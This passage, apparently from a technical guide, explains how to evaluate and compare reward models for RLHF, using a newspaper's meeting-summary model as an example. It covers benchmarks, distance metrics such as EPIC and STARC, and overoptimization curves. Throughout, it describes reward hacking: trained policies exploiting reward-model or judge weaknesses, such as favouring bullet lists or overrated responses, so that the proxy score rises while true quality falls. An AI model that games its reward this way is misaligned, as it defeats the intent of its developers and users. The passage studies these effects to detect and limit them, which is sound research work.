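In most of these studies another model supplied the gold reward, so they show agreement between models, not agreement with people. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had human voters judge the trained policies instead. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 12 metrics and 12 domains. Seven of the metrics use 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The team calculated these seven metrics for seven categories of prompt. The other five metrics use questions with checkable answers from five existing evaluations, with 32 answers to each question from the same model.

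The team chose nine popular reward models that had scored well on the first RewardBench. Each reward model scored 16 answers that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had written to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the team then trained Llama to favour the top-scoring answer over a randomly chosen lower one. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reinforcement learning loop. They put the nine resulting language models on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes.

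The best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, though by less than the margin of error. Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the final ranking, and the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77. Each reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the ranking better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 for accuracy. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain.

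Another metric measured how accurately a reward model ranked 20 language models overall, and it had almost no relation to the outcome. Training uses the scores for individual answers, and a reward model can misjudge many of these and still rank the language models correctly, because its errors average out over thousands of comparisons.

These results support accuracy as a first test, but the correlation of 0.77 is imprecise. With nine reward models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team compared dozens of combinations of metric and category before naming the best. The test votes and the final votes came from the same website, so the test matched the eventual use unusually well. DPO also trained on a fixed set of answers from the original model, which gave the policy fewer chances to find outputs that the reward model misjudges.

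That difference may also explain why building the reward model and the policy on related language models mattered less here. A reward model built on InternLM2, a different family of language models, produced the third-best policy, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B, like the policy, produced no improvement.

### Equal scores and different policies in 2026

Recent work on AI judges adds evidence that accuracy on a fixed test can mislead. Lai's team trained two copies of the same language model, each with a different judge. The judges scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, and both copies' reward rose steadily. One copy kept improving on outside evaluations, while the other collapsed.

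The judges also gave reasons for their verdicts, and the reasons differed more than the verdicts did. In one example, a judge correctly favours a sympathetic reply to somebody whose presentation went badly, but cites the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on that judge could learn to write lists. On one benchmark, 59% of the correct verdicts from the judge behind the collapse came with unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the other judge. Across all the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy alone correlated only weakly with policy quality (0.22 to 0.38). When they counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96.

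Those last figures come from a few policies, and some of the judges had been trained to give better reasons. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference reasons and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. The method works only for judges that explain themselves, and the explanation may not be what produced the verdict. Still, reading 50 explanations takes little time, and the newspaper would notice if its judge repeatedly praised answers for using bullet points.

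*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that training with a more accurate judge usually produced a worse policy. The policies were trained to write stories, using judges that either reasoned before giving a verdict or gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak gold reward. The same pattern appeared across versions of one reasoning judge, where a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

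The gold reward in this study came from a verdict-only model of the same family as all the judges, so it may have favoured policies trained with similar judges. When a different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the verdict-only side 42 times, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy that the gold reward favoured began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues therefore show that test accuracy can fail to predict training results, but not that verdict-only judges lead to better writing.

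Accuracy can still be useful despite these results. Policies trained with judges that the team had fitted to the task reached higher peak performance than policies trained with the same judges unmodified, and larger judges generally did better than smaller ones. Together with the other experiments, this suggests using a fixed test to reject poor reward models and something closer to real training to choose among the good ones.

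### Building the test

The newspaper should begin with how it will use the scores, because each use needs different test data.

| Use | Outputs to label | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Several summaries of each meeting from the model in service | Quality of the summary with the top score, compared with a random pick and with the best available |
| Reinforcement learning | Summaries from the starting policy and from a short trial run, including pairs in which both are good | Accuracy in each category, and the spread of scores within each meeting |
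| Sending doubtful cases to an editor | A random sample of everyday summaries | Calibration |

Pairs of good summaries matter for reinforcement learning because the policy will soon stop writing bad ones. Wen and colleagues found in their experiments that tests comparing high-ranking answers with middling ones predicted PPO results best, while tests comparing middling answers with poor ones worked better for best-of-n. They also found that labelling more answers per prompt often improved a best-of-n test more than adding prompts did, though the benefit soon shrank when the labelling budget was small.

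All these tests need outputs from the policy that the newspaper intends to train, because another language model may never make the same mistakes. If a test used another model's careful summaries, it would contain no invented sums of money, and a reward model that gives high scores to invented sums would pass. The trial run is needed for the same reason, because some habits appear only once training has begun to reward them.

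Experimental support for this advice is mixed. When Wen's team built test sets from the policy's own answers, prediction did not consistently improve. But their reward models differed only in how many random label errors they had learned from, and the effects of such errors probably show up on answers from any source. Reward models from different developers are more likely to fail on particular kinds of output, and a test set can reveal those failures only if it includes outputs of that kind.

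With the test set ready, the newspaper can proceed as follows:

1. Score every candidate reward model on the same pairs and drop those that are clearly worse, looking at the weakest category as well as the average. Only the pairs on which two models disagree can separate them. If they disagree on 100 of 500 pairs and one is right on 60 of those, it leads by 4 points, but tossing coins would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.
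2. Check that the remaining models give usefully different scores to different summaries of the same meeting. If a model comes from another family than the policy, refit it from the policy's own starting model.
3. Train a small policy briefly with each of the two or three best, and have people compare the results without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about 5 points.
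4. Run the winner once on a set of pairs that nobody has used for any earlier choice, and report that figure.

The last step guards against inflated scores, which also affect public benchmarks. Suppose a developer tests 20 reward models on 500 pairs and keeps the best, and each model would be right 75% of the time in the long run. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 78.6% on average, and the extra 3.6 points are luck. Deliberate tuning to a public test inflates scores further, as does test material in the training data.

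Malik's team found that scores on the old and new RewardBench agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the old version. Among the nine models that Frick and colleagues selected from the old version's high scorers, those with better scores tended to do worse in the human vote. With so few models, this could be chance, but a benchmark can become much less useful for choosing among models that have already scored well on it. The newspaper's test will become less useful in the same way if its developers keep reusing it, so each new round of candidates needs some new pairs.

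## Measuring the difference between two reward functions

Each time the newspaper refits its reward model, it gets a new reward function, which is a rule that gives each output a number. Before she pays anyone to label more summaries, the editor will want to know how much the new function differs from the old one. She can compare them without labels or a training run, because both can score the same summaries in minutes. Researchers make the same comparison in simulations, where they write the true reward function themselves, fit a reward model to judgements generated from it, and measure how far the model is from the true function. That distance is the model's error. The editor is comparing two learned models, so the distance shows how much the reward function changed, but not which version is better.

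*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that comparing reward functions by training a policy on each takes a lot of computation, and that a policy may perform badly because of faulty training rather than a faulty reward. A policy can also perform well despite a faulty reward. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on it still chooses A, so nobody notices the fault until A becomes unavailable and the policy picks C over B.

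### Why raw differences mislead

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, never changes which policy earns the most. If the old version scores three meeting summaries 1, 2 and 3, and the new version scores them 10, 12 and 14, the scores differ by 10 on average. But the new version has only doubled the old scores and added 8, so the same policy still earns the most. Two versions can also give very similar scores but rank the summaries in opposite orders, as with 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 versus 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

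In tasks with several steps, a designer can change the numbers in another harmless way, called potential shaping. The designer picks a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for every state $s$ that the task can be in. When an action $a$ moves the task from state $s$ to state $s'$, the reward becomes

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. For example, a robot might move between a hall with potential 0 and a kitchen with potential 10, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Entering the kitchen adds 5 to the reward, leaving it adds −10, and staying there for a step adds −5. If the robot enters and leaves at the next step, the additions total $5 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 0$. If it stays forever, they total $5 - 2.5 - 1.25 - \dots = 0$. The additions along any route cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state,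 which the policy can't affect. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best, and that any other kind of added bonus changes which are best for some reward and some environment.

### EPIC step by step

Gleave's team designed a distance that ignores all three changes and called it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The calculation begins by putting each reward function into a canonical form:

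$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. In words, one takes the reward for a move, subtracts the average reward for moves out of the old state, adds the discounted average for moves out of the new state, and subtracts the discounted average over all moves. In the robot example, the shaping bonus averages 2.5 for moves out of the hall, −7.5 for moves out of the kitchen and −2.5 overall. For the move from hall to kitchen, the canonical form turns the bonus of 5 into

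$$5 + 0.5 \times (-7.5) - 2.5 - 0.5 \times (-2.5) = 0.$$

The bonus also vanishes for the other three moves, so adding it to a reward function leaves the canonical form unchanged.

Next, one chooses a set of moves, which Gleave's team call the coverage distribution, and calculates the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards on it. Correlation ignores shifts and positive rescaling. The last step turns it into a distance:

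$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exactly opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

For a model that writes one response to one prompt, the first step is just to subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its responses. The task ends after the response, so nothing follows the new state, and the overall average is a constant, which correlation ignores. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) centres scores in this way for the same reason, since a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy.

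If the old version scored three responses 1, 2 and 3, possible new versions compare with it as follows:

| New scores | Correlation | Distance | Response ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14 | 1 | 0 | Third, as before |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Second |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Third, as before |
| 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 1 | First |

A measure that compares only the distributions of scores, such as maximum mean discrepancy, would show no change in the last three rows, because they contain the same three numbers as the old scores. EPIC detects the change, but gives the same distance whether or not the winning response changes.

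Comparing scores without centring them within each meeting can hide a complete reversal. Suppose the old version scores three summaries of a routine meeting 1, 2 and 3, and three summaries of a budget meeting 11, 12 and 13. The new version scores them 3, 2 and 1, and 13, 12 and 11. Across all six summaries, the correlation is 0.95 and the distance only 0.16, because both versions score the budget meeting higher. After centring, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1. Reward models fitted to comparisons are prone to this problem because labellers compare summaries of the same meeting, which doesn't determine how one meeting's scores should relate to another's.

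Two versions with an EPIC distance of 0 can still train different policies, because EPIC ignores the overall scale of the scores, and a larger scale can weaken the KL penalty. The newspaper should record both the distance and the typical spread of scores within a meeting.

The distance can also be above 0 when two versions rank every response alike. Scores of 1, 2 and 30 put the three responses in the same order as 1, 2 and 3, but the distance is 0.24. The difference doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order. It can matter for a trained policy, which produces a range of responses. Under the scores 1, 2 and 30, a policy that writes the first and third responses equally often is much better than one that always writes the second, while under 1, 2 and 3 the two policies are equally good. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that, in a single choice, two reward functions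 rank all such mixtures the same way only if one can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

### What EPIC guarantees

Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with a better one. If $R_A$ is the true reward and $R_B$ the learned one, the regret of interest is how much true reward one loses by using the best policy for $R_B$ instead of the best policy for $R_A$. Gleave's team prove that

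$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the numbers in $R_A$. The guarantee holds in environments that nobody has tested, which no trial run can offer. But it depends on $K$, which says how well the chosen moves cover what the two best policies do. If a policy makes some move 50 times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution, $K$ is at least 50. For text, $K$ can be enormous. If the newspaper compares two reward models on its current model's summaries, and training leads to a summary that the current model would write once in a million attempts, $K$ could be around a million and the guarantee would be worthless.

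A test of EPIC in a simulated maze measured how far four reward models were from the true reward, using the moves of a policy acting at random. Two models fitted to labels or preferences were at distances of 0.04 and 0.07, and policies trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Two models fitted by imitating an expert were at 0.57 and 0.78, and policies trained on those did badly. The same pattern held when a wall in the maze was moved.

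The researchers also built a reward function, Mirage, to make their measure fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than at the real goal. Measured on random moves, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward. On an expert's moves the distance was 0.00005, because the expert never goes near the spot. Yet a policy trained on Mirage did about as badly as any in the experiment. When the researchers mixed the expert's moves with random ones, some paths went around the wall and passed near the spot, and the distance rose to 0.40.

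Covering more moves isn't always better, though. The canonical form averages over moves between every pair of states, including impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward for such a move is close to arbitrary, since nothing like it was in the training data. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to average mostly over moves that could happen.

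### The STARC objection

Skalse's team, which included Gleave, accept EPIC's bound but argue that it limits the wrong quantity. The bound is relative to the size of the rewards, which can be large even if all policies earn nearly the same total. Suppose shaping puts the rewards for individual moves in the thousands, while the best policy earns only 1 point more than the worst. A guarantee that the loss won't exceed 50 points is then useless, because no policy can lose more than 1 point. It is more useful to compare the loss with the gap between the best and worst policies.

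STARC metrics, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, provide a bound of that kind. They also begin with a canonical form. One version subtracts from each reward the total that some fixed policy would expect from the old state, adds the discounted total it would expect from the new state, and averages over the next states an action can lead to. It then divides the result by its own size and measures the distance between the two standardised functions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be what policy $\pi$ earns under the first reward function, and suppose the second function rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then

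$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \times \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \times d,$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant for the environment. This covers any two policies, not just the best ones. Skalse and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. For some pair of policies, the loss is at least a fixed fraction of the same product, so a large distance always means that some choice between policies would go badly wrong. EPIC lacks this property, and can assign a positive distance to two functions that rank every policy identically.

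These are stronger guarantees, but a distance of 0.1 still doesn't mean a loss of 10%, because $U$ may be large. In 49,152 comparisons of random reward functions in small artificial environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for a STARC metric and 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates from samples are less reliable. For a simulated robot arm, the team compared the true reward with a potential-shaped copy of it, a random reward and the opposite reward. The estimated distances were in the right order but inaccurate. The distance to the copy should have been 0 and came out at 0.90, against 1.38 for the random reward and 1.71 for the opposite one.

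For single responses, EPIC and STARC use nearly the same arithmetic. The total a policy expects from a prompt is the average score of its responses, so STARC's canonical form, like EPIC's, is each score minus the prompt's average.

### Gaps in the data

In longer tasks, both the canonical form and the correlation need many moves, and a dataset may contain few of them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a grid of 100 squares. The grid has 10,000 pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. The usual way of estimating EPIC divides the sum of the available rewards by the number expected if no moves were missing, so missing moves distort the averages and some of the shaping remains.

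The paper tests the effect of missing moves on eight states with a constant reward and random shaping. A correct canonical form would give the same value every time. The values were identical when every move was present, but their standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the moves missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. The paper also proposes a distance, SRRD, which averages over the moves that are present and adds terms to cancel the leftover shaping. Under the paper's assumptions, SRRD's worst-case error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

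They then used each distance to identify which agent had produced a given reward function. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 tests and than DARD in 24. Its lead was clearest for hand-written rewards, but the researchers had added potential shaping to several of these, and SRRD is built to remove such shaping. They also object that STARC metrics require estimates of future reward, which can take nearly as much work as the training that a distance is meant to avoid.

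The newspaper can largely avoid this problem because its reward model can score any summary on request. The problem matters more when the only data are logs of past runs by an agent that earns rewards at each step of a long task.

### One overrated response

Even with complete data, a distance is an average, and one large error can disappear in it. Imagine 1,000 responses to the same prompt. The true reward and the proxy reward give identical scores to 999 of them, with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a top score of about 3.2. The last response is terrible. Its true score is −4, the lowest of all, but the proxy gives it 4, the highest. The squares of the 999 ordinary scores add up to about 999, so the correlation is very nearly

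$$\rho = \frac{999 - 4 \times 4}{999 + 4 \times 4} \approx 0.97.$$

The distance is 0.13, and pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. But best-of-1,000 on these responses picks the terrible one, so its regret is the entire gap between the best response and the worst.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that explains why 0.97 gives so little protection. Let $p$ be the average proxy score of a new policy, in standard deviations above the average of the original one. The change in true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

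$$\rho\,p - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the original. It is the squared ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the original policy's responses, minus 1. A policy that picks at random from the half of the responses with the higher proxy scores has a $\chi^2$ of 1 and a $p$ of about 0.8, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.6. A policy that always gives the top response has a $\chi^2$ of 999 and a $p$ of about 4. The bound then allows the true reward to fall by 4 standard deviations, and in this example it falls by exactly that much, so no true reward with the same correlation could make that choice worse.

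Real proxies can fail in this way too. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and RLHF. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward on an ordinary policy's behaviour, but training on the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than before training.

How often a reward model greatly overrates a response depends on how its errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined two open reward models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and mostly found scores close to a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. When they searched for text that one of the models would overrate, the sequences they found scored only about 2 points above average, and a chat model would practically never have written them. This is some reassurance about enormous errors, but the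 terrible response in the example only has to outscore the others, so a proxy with ordinary scores can still select it.

### When to compute a distance, and on which outputs

A distance is most informative when one of the two rewards is known to be right, as in a simulation, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends it for that case. Even then, it separates good reward functions from bad ones better than it ranks the good ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports experiments in which language models wrote and revised reward functions for simulated robots. The best of these were 0.2 to 0.45 from the benchmark's own reward, while random ones were 0.65 to 0.74 away. Among the best, distance barely correlated with how well the trained robots performed (−0.08 and 0.08 on two sets of tasks). The researchers measured the distances on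 the moves of a competent policy, so they may have missed differences that mattered earlier in training.

The distance between versions of a learned model is worth computing at every change, including when the newspaper replaces the AI judge that applies a rubric. A large distance means that old test results may no longer apply and the new version needs fresh labels. The editor should compare each version with the original as well as the previous one, because small changes accumulate. If each of five updates has a correlation of 0.98 with the version before it, the correlation between the fifth and the original can be as low as 0.54.

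A small distance between two learned models is weaker evidence that they are right. Gleave and colleagues suggest that reward models are more likely to be right when many of them, fitted by different methods or to different data, are close together. But two versions fitted to the same labels may share the same errors, which the distance between them can't reveal.

The choice of outputs matters more than the choice of formula. The newspaper should use at least three sets of summaries:

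- everyday summaries from the model in service
- summaries from a short trial run trained on the new version
- the summaries that each version scores highest in large batches

Anyone comparing the two reward functions should calculate one distance for everyday summaries and another for the trial run's summaries, since a few hundred unusual summaries would have little effect on an average over thousands of ordinary ones. If the new version is close to the old one on everyday summaries but far from it on the trial run's, it has begun to reward something different, and somebody should read the trial run's summaries before training continues.

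The editor can also measure the loss at the top directly. For each of 200 meetings, she draws 16 summaries, picks the one the new version ranks first, and checks how far its score under the old version falls below the old version's highest score. The loss will probably be small for most meetings. She should give the 20 meetings with the largest losses to the reporter who attended them, because the scores alone can't show which version is wrong.

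## How optimisation widens the gap between reward and quality

A reward model that scores ordinary summaries accurately can still fail when training or best-of-n sampling selects for its highest scores, because some of those scores go to outputs it overrates. How much quality suffers depends on how far the optimisation goes.

### Why top scores mislead

Suppose each score from the newspaper's reward model is the summary's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero over all summaries, but the top-scoring summary in a batch tends to have a positive error. If the newspaper draws 16 summaries and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.5 above the average, and about half of the difference will be error. If it draws 1,000, the highest score will be about 4.6 above the average, and about half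 of the difference will still be error.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best-looking of $n$ candidates is overrated on average:

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_n$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real quality, and $\kappa_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 summaries this is 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.77, or about 1.25, and for 1,000 it is about 2.3.

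Random errors of this kind make selection less effective but not harmful. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs is still better, on average, than the highest-scoring of 16. Quality falls only if the errors get worse among the highest-scoring outputs. For example, a reward model that has learned to score longer summaries higher may keep raising its scores as the policy writes summaries far longer than any that labellers compared.

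*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case. Treatments are numbered from 0 to 1, and a model fits a straight line to their past results and recommends treatment 1. The line's average error on those results can be arbitrarily small even though treatment 1 has no benefit.

### The gold-reward experiment

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this with human labellers in 2020. As they optimised harder against their reward model, people liked the summaries less than the model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

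Measuring the whole curve this way would take a huge number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by replacing the labellers with a model:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward model.
2. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred.
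3. They fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing.
4. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold reward along the way.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the proxies are smaller than the gold model to simulate what happens when a large reward model imitates human judgement, which is even more complex.

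Gao's team shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of 1. They found that two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

In both, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The constant $a$ describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues suggest that random errors in the proxy mainly lower $a$, while its failures on unfamiliar outputs mainly raise $b$.

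The formulas came from trial and error, not from a theory. But the best-of-n formula was chosen using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start of training, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of outputs drawn:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

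Suppose that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for the newspaper's reward model. The gold reward is then $d - 0.25d^2$:

| Summaries drawn ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The gold reward peaks at $d = a/(2b) = 2$ and returns to its starting value at $d = 4$. The proxy score rises throughout the table, so the editor would see no sign of trouble in it. Sixteen summaries bring 90% of the possible gain in gold reward, and getting the remaining 10% takes nine times as much computation.

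With the same constants, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1} \approx 20$, a KL divergence of about 400 nats. This doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is safer, since in Gao's experiments it used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same change in reward. This may be because much of the policy's movement affected neither the proxy nor the gold reward. A KL limit that works for one method is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for another. When compared at equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

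### What moves the peak

Larger reward models could be optimised against for longer before quality began to fall. With the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, and the model's size predicted the height of the peak in quality.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times didn't raise it.

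Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started higher than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. That comparison covered only two sizes, and in a newer experiment larger policies peaked earlier. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies with judges that reason before giving a verdict. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of a run of about 460 steps, the one with 4 billion parameters around step 320, and the one with 8 billion around step 130. These peaks are given in training steps rather than KL divergence, so the largest policy may simply have moved away from its starting point faster. Even so, a developer who switches to a larger policy shouldn't assume that the old number of steps is still safe.

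In Gao's experiments, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold reward that policies reached at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did raise the proxy reward at that divergence, which widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao's team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

A strong penalty can also stop the policy well before the peak. Raychev's team varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which is calculated from wins in pairwise comparisons. Over that range, the stronger penalties had mostly prevented improvement.

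### Turning the curve into a stopping point

The newspaper can estimate its own curve by having readers rate random summaries, best-of-4 summaries and best-of-16 summaries. If the gains over random summaries are 0.64 and 0.90, dividing each by its $d$ gives about 0.80 and 0.66. The line $a - bd$ through these two points has $a \approx 1$ and $b \approx 0.25$, which puts the stopping point near 147 summaries.

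An estimate from two such points is sensitive to small changes in the ratings, however. If readers had rated the best of 16 0.05 higher, the predicted peak would have moved from 147 summaries to about 2,100. The newspaper should collect ratings at larger values of $n$, on both sides of the predicted peak, before it relies on the prediction. Until then it can keep drawing 16 summaries, which is well short of the peak on either estimate.

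*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) tested a curve of the same shape against human judgement. The researchers took existing human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, and calculated how the average rating changed as they gave more weight to items with high proxy scores. A formula with one term in $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and another in KL predicted the gain on held-out items better than the $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ term alone. At the largest divergence they checked, adding the KL term cut the prediction error by 8% to 44%, depending on the dataset. But that divergence was only 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 sampling reaches 0.19. The study therefore supports the beginning of the curve but doesn't show where people's ratings would peak.

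The constants apply only to the setup that produced them. Choi and colleagues advise collecting fresh ratings whenever the proxy, the judge's prompt, the scoring rule or the human target changes. The newspaper therefore needs a new curve if it gives its rubric to a new AI judge or if readers begin to want different things from a summary. The optimisation method matters too. When Choi's team trained a policy with DPO and used a separate reward model as the truth, the policy achieved only about half the gain of ideal reweighting at the same divergence.

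The newspaper could also use soft best-of-n, in which a program picks a candidate at random but is more likely to choose those with higher scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tuned the degree of softness using known true rewards and obtained considerably better outputs than ordinary best-of-n in a simulation where the proxy failed at the top of its range. The benefit was modest in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studied robots choosing among 75 candidate actions. No single setting was best for both completing the task and avoiding safety violations across all the types of error tested.

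### Separate budgets for movement and data

More preference data should let a policy move further before quality falls, but Gao's results gave no clean rule for how much further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible response has an independent quality, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The policy may move by at most $K$ nats, the developers have $M$ comparisons, and a share $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. The average gain in quality is then at most

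$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit comes from how far the policy can move. With a budget of $K$ nats, no policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its reward model is. The second limit comes from the amount of data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the developers know nothing about the rest. They can do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$ responses.

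If the newspaper has 60,000 comparisons and 1% of responses suit each prompt, the second limit is about 7.1 nats, and a movement budget larger than that cannot raise the highest possible gain in quality. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit rises by only 2.3 nats and the highest possible gain by about 15%. Developers who spend more on labels can therefore let the policy move a little further, but not in proportion to what they spend.

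The formula gives a ceiling but doesn't describe the fall in quality after the peak. A reward model that gave every unfamiliar response an average score would make quality level off. But real reward models extrapolate, and may give their highest scores to unfamiliar responses that are much worse than average.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached for any $n$ up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fit almost as well, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. They added comparisons only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the experiment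 doesn't show how much extra labels on the same prompts would help. They also selected among existing responses and didn't train a policy or ask people to judge the responses.

### Rubrics that stopped working

Training against an AI judge with a rubric can produce the same rise and fall. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions (*Rubric Dropout*, August 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded each answer against a rubric of about 30 criteria. Every 20 steps, the team tested the model on 1,000 new medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Both the training judge and a gold judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these answers. The gold judge cost 20 times as much, so the team used it only for testing.

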